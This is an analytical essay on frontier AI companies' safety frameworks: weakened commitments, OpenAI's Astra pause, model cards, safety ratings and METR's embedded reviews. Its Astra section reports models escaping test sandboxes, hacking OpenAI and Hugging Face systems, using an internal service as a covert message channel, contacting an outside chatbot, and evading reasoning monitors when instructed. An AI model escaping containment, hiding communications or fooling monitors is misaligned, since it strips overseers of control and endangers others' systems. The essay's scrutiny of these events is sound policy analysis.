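These cases are known because someone objected to them, so they can't show what is typical. In this small group, though, the companies that disclosed least also received the least coverage of what they had weakened. Anthropic received far more criticism in 2026 for a change it explained in thousands of words. A lot of the difference is because Anthropic had given up a much more important promise, but a company deciding how to publish its next revision might still conclude that explaining a change openly brings more criticism.

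The attention gap could be smaller in AI than for emissions. There are only about a dozen frameworks, and a few specialists can read every new version, which nobody could do for a thousand companies. However, an emissions target has a number and a deadline, so it is at least possible to spot a failure. An AI company can rewrite a threshold before any model reaches it, leaving no failure to report.

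A simple measure would be the share of improvements a company discloses minus the share of weakenings it discloses. Before reading the company's announcement, two people would compare each new version of its framework with the last one and label every important change as stronger, weaker or neutral. They would then check which changes the company had disclosed. If it disclosed all four of its improvements and one of its five weakenings, the gap would be 100% − 20% = 80 percentage points. A company that disclosed both at the same rate would score zero.

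SaferAI listed five groups of weaker wording in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company's announcement mentions at most one of them, and only if "sharpened" counts as disclosure, so the company disclosed either 0% or 20%. To calculate the share of improvements it disclosed, researchers would have to compare the old and new texts themselves, because a list of improvements taken from the announcement would always give 100%. They could also calculate the difference between the two shares for press coverage by counting which changes a fixed set of newspapers reported within a month.

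The score would need careful interpretation because it counts removing an adjective the same as removing a commitment to pause. A company could also lower its score by announcing trivial weakenings while hiding a serious one. The labelled list would therefore be more useful than the score, and researchers should publish both.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies can reply that weakening a text sometimes improves it. The first thresholds were guesses about a new technology, and a company that refused to correct a bad guess would waste effort on the wrong danger. SaferAI accepts this, and adds that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document. xAI's multiple-choice limits were probably bad guesses. Google DeepMind may also have had a good reason to drop "2x", since the speed of AI progress is hard to measure.

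A company with a good reason for changing a commitment can publish that reason. Anthropic did so in April 2026, after readers found one of its thresholds ambiguous. The threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could mean that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic explained both readings and said it meant the first. Critics may still dislike the threshold, but they can see what changed and why.

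In a useful change note, a company would give the old and new wording, admit when the new wording is weaker, and explain what it had learned. By late May 2026, Anthropic's website had marked-up copies for four of the seven revisions to its safety framework, but not for the two largest, in October 2024 and February 2026. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table of dropped commitments would work better for those two.

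The most informative thing a company could disclose in a change note is whether any current or forthcoming model would have failed the old rule. If Anthropic had written in May 2025 that its security already met the old standard, the timing of the footnote would have looked much less suspicious. An admission that its security fell short would have shown readers that it had changed the rule to fit the launch. A company may not want to reveal a weakness to potential thieves, but it could show the evidence to an independent reviewer and publish only the answer.

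California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the framework they publish under state law. However, the rule doesn't clearly cover separate voluntary policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their more detailed promises in such policies.

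## Has a framework ever made a company do something costly?

A company gives up fairly little under a voluntary framework until a model nears one of its thresholds. OpenAI reached that point in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It stopped some training, held back its largest planned training run and limited what Astra's users could do, but it released the model within four weeks.

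This is the clearest case showing that a framework can change what a company does. But OpenAI's models had hacked another company a month earlier, so OpenAI would probably have taken some of these steps without a framework.

### OpenAI and Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models used an internal service for fetching software components both as a secret message board and as a route to the internet. Astra was not involved.

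OpenAI announced its concern about Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

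Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The pause covered the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing. If a project uses 100 units of computing power and OpenAI monitors 60 of them, the monitoring adds about 12 units.

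OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls and continued some training and testing, though most readers would take the promise to mean that work on Astra would stop.

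OpenAI can reasonably argue that the clause never required it to halt anything. The clause applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that one had until 1 September. The clause also requires OpenAI only to specify standards, and by that date the company had specified them and put many of them into practice.

A stricter reader could point to another passage, which requires extra safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks, so it may have been settling its standards while some work on Astra went ahead. Outsiders can't tell whether any of that work came too early. OpenAI also wrote the Critical standard itself, so it decided what would end a halt.

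OpenAI probably kept its promise as worded, but the promise would have been hard to break. In April 2025, the company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level.

The framework also required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has further filters for requests the model doesn't refuse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version also refuses more advanced security work, such as writing code to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. At first, OpenAI made that ability available only to a small group of testers.

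Monitoring may be both the most expensive safeguard on OpenAI's Astra model and the weakest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place, but the company was paying a "significant compute cost" for monitoring that this model is better able to escape.

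### The framework or the hack?

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with the dates. If the training pause lasted a full two weeks and was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. In its 1 September account, OpenAI also describes the pause as following the Hugging Face incident.

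Other measures are more closely tied to the framework. OpenAI wrote that it extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use once it determined that the model might be Critical.

| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Straight after the July hack | The hack |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably by 4 August | The hack |
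| Paused Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | The framework |
| Monitored all of Astra's tool use | From 7 August | The framework |
| Held back its largest run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's cyber abilities | From 3 September | The framework |
| Stopped training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A new escape |

The last pause shows that OpenAI will stop work even when no threshold prompts it to. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work.

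In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff responded much too slowly. OpenAI has since built a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The company was also under other pressures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left, and notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause was a legitimate effort but also that more researchers would have left without it. In Washington, lawmakers were calling for new controls after the hacking incidents, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office was publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

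Anthropic is a rough comparison. Like OpenAI, it was preparing to sell shares, and its models had broken into outside systems during tests. But in February it had dropped its pledge to pause, and in mid-August it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This suggests that OpenAI's framework made some difference. What happened at OpenAI was more alarming, though, because its models had escaped, while Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake.

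OpenAI might well have tightened Astra's security after the hack anyway. But it would have had much less reason to announce that Astra was dangerous if it hadn't defined "Critical" in advance and promised to act on it. OpenAI also didn't invoke its competitor clause in any of its main statements on Astra, although a rival's unprotected model could have given it grounds to relax its own safeguards.

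### What happened to the rewrite

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The day before, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

Since then the company has published a good deal about safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This requirement would be stricter than the Critical clause in one way, because it would apply before a model reached any threshold. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

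In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two days later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The internal Safety Advisory Group "may" examine those decisions but isn't required to.

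None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's list of safety news, *Safety*, includes no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's practice therefore now goes beyond its framework, whereas critics usually complain that companies do less than their frameworks say. This is better than having a strict framework that nobody follows. But OpenAI could drop any practice that isn't in the framework without having to revise the framework or explain why.

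### Anthropic's protections of May 2025

Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt more than a year earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its level 3 protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone make a biological or similar weapon, though it hadn't established that it could. The protections included filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger security for the model's weights.

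Such filters cost money and annoy customers. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had reported in a paper on "constitutional classifiers" that a test version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The filters Anthropic deployed may have cost less.

The framework's influence is easier to see here than in the Astra case, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an embarrassing hack and California had not yet passed its law. But the protections didn't require the company to give up a product, and it had narrowed its promise about insider theft eight days before the launch. The case is good evidence that a framework can make a company accept a moderate burden, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have accepted a long delay.

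### Mythos, and danger as advertising

In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, to selected partners before it released a version to the public. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The public version followed in June, with stronger safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

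Anthropic lost some possible sales by restricting Mythos, but its framework is unlikely to have been the reason for the restriction, because the company had removed references to cyberattacks from the framework in February. The decision is therefore better evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product than that a framework can make it do so.

Critics say companies use such restrictions to advertise how powerful their models are. They made the same charge in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later. A company that calls its model too dangerous for the public is also telling customers and investors that the model is extraordinarily capable. Limiting access may make the model even more desirable.

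OpenAI's material on Astra mixes safety warnings with promotion. The safety overview opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and the next sentence announces that it has reached Critical. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses a safety test inspired by the Hugging Face hack as a selling point. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none, so OpenAI said customers could delegate work to Astra "with greater confidence".

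The companies can reply that the danger is real. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Astra found two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws exist. A company interested only in publicity would also have had little reason to reveal that its new model was better at evading monitors, or to warn customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work.

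This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invent the danger. It doesn't refute the milder claim that they benefit from talking about it, since an accurate warning can be good publicity. The restrictions matter more than the warnings, because a company could get most of the publicity without turning away any customers.

### Missing and late model cards

Companies have also failed to keep much easier promises. Google and xAI both signed the Seoul pledge, and so agreed to be open about how they put their safety frameworks into practice. Companies usually do this with a model card (or system card).

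Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental, although paying subscribers could already use the model. It published a short card about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that the card didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google's fuller report, published later still, disclosed that the model had set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks. By then, people had been using the model for weeks.

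xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card on 20 August, six weeks later and on the same date as its finished framework. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible". A year later he was "proud" that his own company was "erring on the side of caution" over Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

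The obvious explanation is that these companies were competing to release models quickly, though outsiders can't prove it. If a company has already tested a model, writing up the results is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing its training. If it hasn't finished the tests, releasing the model is a worse problem than the missing card. In either case, Google and xAI could have kept their commitments by launching a few weeks later.

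### What a costly act says about motive

Public attention explains much of why AI companies skipped cheap model cards in 2025 but stopped expensive training in 2026. Few people outside the field notice a missing model card, but many people were watching OpenAI after its models hacked another company.

Even a company that doesn't care about safety will keep its word if outsiders are likely enough to notice a breach. After the hack, OpenAI could hardly count on hiding a reckless decision about Astra, so it might have paused whether or not it cared about safety.

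The size of the cost is also inconclusive evidence. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, not counting the cost of the pause. Some of the spending also protected OpenAI, since a model that can break into Hugging Face can damage its developer's systems too.

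A costly act can still rule out the simplest form of the accusation, that a company's safety policy never affects what it does. OpenAI's August measures and Anthropic's filters both do that, and they reduce some risk whatever the motive. Motive matters mainly for predicting what a company will do when fewer people are watching or when keeping its promise costs more.

Sacrifices that a company makes in private would be more informative. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. But outsiders know about this case only because OpenAI chose to publish it, and a company is more likely to publicise the times it paused than the times it decided not to.

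## Do safety ratings reward well-written frameworks over well-followed ones?

People who don't have time to read a company's safety framework, or to check whether the company follows it, can look up a rating. The main ones come from SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. SaferAI scores only what companies have written, so its ratings reward well-written frameworks whether or not the companies follow them. The other two also count some of what companies do. But the Future of Life Institute learns about most of that from the companies' own publications, and it has no indicator for whether a company kept to its framework.

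### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into an overall grade.

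Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

One of the six domains grades the text of the safety frameworks. Two others mainly grade conduct. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company has run on its flagship models, and "current harms" covers how safely the models behave in standard tests, along with real incidents, privacy and military use. The remaining three grade both documents and conduct.

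| Company | Has a framework | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | No | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

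The five companies with frameworks rank in almost the same order on all three grades, so the ones with better documents also got better grades for conduct. Averaging only the two conduct grades would rank all nine companies in the same order as their overall grades, apart from three ties. Anthropic's first place is therefore not due to good writing alone.

Framework grades match current harms grades less closely than they match risk assessment grades. On the American scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, Meta and xAI each scored a full point lower for current harms than for their frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, scored a full point higher. Across all nine companies, the framework grade has a correlation of about 0.95 with the risk assessment grade and about 0.70 with the current harms grade.

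One likely reason is that reviewers learn about a company's risk assessments largely from its system cards and other reports, so a company that writes a lot can do well on both. Outsiders, by contrast, run many of the tests that count towards current harms. But nine companies are too few to rule out chance, and frameworks don't cover most of the harms in question. xAI's failing grade, for example, is due in large part to reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children, which is terrible conduct but doesn't breach a policy about catastrophic risk.

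The index's closest check on compliance is an indicator of whether companies kept the Seoul pledge to develop a framework. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' individual claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The reviewers found gaps in practice that a framework score would not show. No company had run a trial to measure how much the flagship models in the index help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index also raises the charge of safety-washing in its discussion of risk assessment, describing companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

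### The "moving goalpost", and Mistral's objection

The four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. The reviewers called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular.

Yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, and its overall grade was the same C+ as in the previous edition, before it dropped the pledge. The reviewers grade companies against fixed standards, and they considered Anthropic's text the most detailed even without the pledge. That is reasonable, but someone who saw only the letter grade would not know that the company had withdrawn its most important promise. An index that reported changes in commitments separately would be more useful.

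Mistral objected to the method itself. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, because businesses that download Mistral's models can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Standard tests also measure the model before a business has added its own controls. But Z.ai and Alibaba release open models too, and both did better than Mistral on current harms. Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's F for its framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one and hadn't, and an open developer can write down what it will test for as easily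 as a closed one.

The reviewers' known concerns about advanced AI could lead them to grade every company harshly, but it is less clear why those concerns would lead them to favour one leading company over another.

### What SaferAI admits about its scores

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework could score lower than one with weak practices and a thorough framework. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers. It stopped counting them partly because they favoured large companies that publish a lot, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described an open-ended way of searching for new risks, but readers couldn't tell from its framework whether it still did this.

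Companies may also break the promises that earned them points. SaferAI cites xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4 had also exceeded the placeholder limits for cyberattack tests in xAI's draft framework, and the final version left those limits out. Someone scoring only the final text would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Even a promise a company keeps may not be worth much. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is any good. A company can earn points for setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also earn points for promising an outside audit, then choose an auditor who knows little about AI or depends on the company for work.

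SaferAI's main defence of its ratings is that companies should write down their safety practices. On that view, a low score is informative even if the company behaves well in private, because outsiders can't hold it to a practice it hasn't disclosed. This argument is convincing for low scores but not for high ones. SaferAI also concedes that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, so a rating designed to expose weak frameworks could increase safety-washing.

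### Which is better, Meta or Google DeepMind?

The most useful disagreement between the raters is over how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

SaferAI explains that Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to working out how a model could lead to a disaster, and to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary language. Other raters count work such as safety research and model cards, which helps Google DeepMind and doesn't appear in SaferAI's scores. Each rating can therefore be right about what it measures. SaferAI's is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what Meta has promised, and AI Lab Watch's to a researcher judging where safety work gets done.

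Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking is also very small. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 50% instead of 10% for its policy on halting development, Google DeepMind's total would have risen by 1.3 points (40 × 0.0325), enough to overtake Meta.

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, but did its own scoring. It rated Google DeepMind slightly above Meta, with a C to a C-. That may reflect different judgement, or the stronger framework that Google DeepMind published in April 2026, after SaferAI's study. Because the two ratings share so much evidence, their agreement on other points, such as Anthropic's first place, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be.

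### Are promises cheaper for smaller companies?

Companies outside the five best-known developers earned 16 of SaferAI's 65 top scores, perhaps because they give up less by making ambitious promises. G42, for instance, scored highly for promising yearly external audits, and its score would be the same if the audits never took place.

The seven companies outside the leading five have 16 of the best scores, which is less suspicious than it looks. If the best scores were spread evenly among all twelve companies, those seven would have about 38. The leading companies still wrote most of the best provisions, even though they are the most likely to have to act on them.

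Some of the smaller companies' promises are also as burdensome for them as for any other company. NVIDIA's safety drills take up staff time whether or not its models are dangerous, and a yearly audit would probably be a bigger burden for G42 than for Google. The promises to discount are those that require nothing until a model crosses a threshold, such as a promise to halt development.

### Lessons from environmental and social ratings

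Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental and social records for decades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters and found that the correlation between any two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. One rater could therefore judge a company responsible while another judged it mediocre.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" studied why raters disagree about companies' environmental, social and governance performance. It traced 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing in different ways, 38% to raters covering different things, and 6% to raters weighting topics differently. It also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence its scores on particular topics. The same could happen on the Future of Life Institute's panel, where a reviewer who trusts a company in general may read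 its framework more kindly. Outsiders can't check, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The dispute over Meta arises mostly because raters cover different things, the kind of disagreement that accounted for 38%. Readers can accept that if they know what each rating covers. It is more worrying when raters disagree about what the same sentence commits a company to, as METR and SaferAI did over xAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions for halting development.

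Evidence also suggests that these ratings reflect what companies disclose more than how they behave. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, found that American companies' scores were associated with how much they voluntarily disclosed, but not with their carbon emissions or their record of obeying labour and environmental laws. The study of emissions targets by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

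AI raters could be making the same mistake, but nobody can test this in the same way. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could compare scores with emissions figures and government records of violations. There is no such record of how often AI companies break their frameworks.

### Reviews of whether companies comply

Independent reviewers could start to build a record of whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes such reviews and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework would keep people safe if the company followed it.

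Such a reviewer could read internal reports, inspect technical systems and interview staff, which a rater working from public documents cannot do. Employees may also do better work when they expect a review, as research on audits in other industries suggests. Staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers.

Homewood and colleagues also describe what could go wrong with their proposal. The desire to keep large clients tempts reviewers to be lenient. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a delayed release would lower the value of their shares. Giving reviewers access also creates a security risk, and the proposal cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

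Finding a suitable reviewer is hard too. The Big Four accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Specialists such as METR know the technology, but they have few staff and had never done a compliance review when the proposal came out. Homewood and colleagues suggest the two could work together.

Vague frameworks are a bigger problem, because a reviewer can't tell whether a company has kept a promise with no clear meaning. Suppose one company makes ten firm promises and keeps eight, while another makes two vague promises and keeps both. A compliance review would give the first 80% and the second 100%, even though the first has probably done more for safety. Readers therefore need a rating of the framework's text to interpret a compliance score.

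The proposal sets out three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a company would let the reviewer see little more than public documents and organisation charts, announce that a review had taken place, and delay no work in response. A company that failed such a review could still safety-wash by advertising that it had been independently reviewed. At the highest level, the reviewer would also examine technical systems, and the company would publish a summary of the findings and delay certain work until it complied in the most important areas.

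### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than this in some ways. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

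METR had already shown that it was willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report used a survey of Anthropic's staff as evidence, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A rater who only checked whether Anthropic had published a Risk Report would have missed the problems METR described.

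That review also had limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public, and METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave it out.

The new access produced its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Holden Karnofsky felt a lot of pressure over this kind of close judgment when he worked on Anthropic's policy. Outsiders used to have to rely on the company's own account of such judgments.

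Readers still can't check the answer themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry in a report about speeding up AI research. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

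Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also doubted that outsiders could do much "verifying" yet, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

Critics doubt that METR is the right organisation to do this. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the arrangement was announced. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, and also thought METR had too few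 people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

METR's criticism of the February report and its doubts about the July models are good evidence that it won't approve whatever Anthropic does, but METR still has no authority over the company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for regulators that can punish a bank. METR can only publish its findings, minus the redactions, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

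## Can a promise made for reputation still hold a company to account?

METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings, so any pressure has to come from the people who read them. The pressure to follow a safety framework also depends on its readers. A company may publish a framework mainly to look responsible, but the framework can still restrain it later if breaking a public promise is embarrassing enough. In that case, the company's motive for publishing matters much less.

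### How words can change conduct

A published promise gives critics something to quote. A critic who thinks a company has released a dangerous model can compare the release with the promise instead of having to win an argument about what counts as dangerous, and a journalist who knows little about AI can report any mismatch. Employees can use the text too, since it is easier to tell a manager that the policy requires a test than that a launch feels rushed.

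GovAI makes a similar argument about Anthropic's old pledge to pause. It never thought a pause was likely, but it believed the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for Anthropic, because the public and perhaps regulators would have reacted.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between what a company says and does about its duties to society, or corporate social responsibility (CSR), isn't necessarily bad. They say ambitious talk can stimulate improvements even if the company never fully lives up to it. They consider talking about responsibility a kind of action, which can change what people in the company expect of each other.

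Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* studies how such aspirations become part of a company's strategic planning. Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose an executive, perhaps wanting only a good headline, approves a promise of a yearly outside review before the company knows anyone who could do one. Somebody at the company then has to find a reviewer, ask for a budget and decide which records to share. If the company stopped after the first review, it would have to explain why.

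The theory is weak because it describes what talk can do, not what it usually does. A defender can call any broken promise an aspiration that needs more time, and a company that is slowly improving may look the same as one that never meant to improve. Delay also matters more for dangerous AI than for most of corporate social responsibility. Cutting waste is still useful if it takes ten years, but safeguards that are ready a year after a company releases a dangerous model may be too late.

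Aspirational talk is also in tension with embarrassment, because the talk needs a patient audience and embarrassment works only if people complain. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) observe that people may now judge all sorts of inconsistencies as hypocrisy. A company that expects this has good reason to say less. The best compromise is probably to be patient with stated goals and strict about firm commitments, which is possible only if companies clearly label which is which.

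### Why embarrassment may not be enough

A company gets much of the reward for a promise when it announces it, and any embarrassment for breaking it comes later. Companies that set emissions targets got better press and ratings at the start, and those that missed their targets suffered no measurable penalty.

Punishing broken promises can also teach companies to write vague ones, as the invented company did when outsiders watched it more closely. Anthropic lost trust by dropping its pledge to pause. Its rivals could conclude that they should keep their promises, or that they should never make such a clear one.

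A published framework's effect on employees is also uncertain. Some will hold managers to its commitments, but others may take pride in working for a responsible company and become less inclined to question it.

### The 2023 White House pledges

The best test of voluntary AI promises so far concerns an older set of pledges, which the Biden White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company with evidence from before 2025. The average score was 53% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

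These scores measure public disclosure. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. A zero therefore means that they found too little public evidence, and it doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish proof. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that contradicted it.

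| What the companies promised | Companies with enough public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
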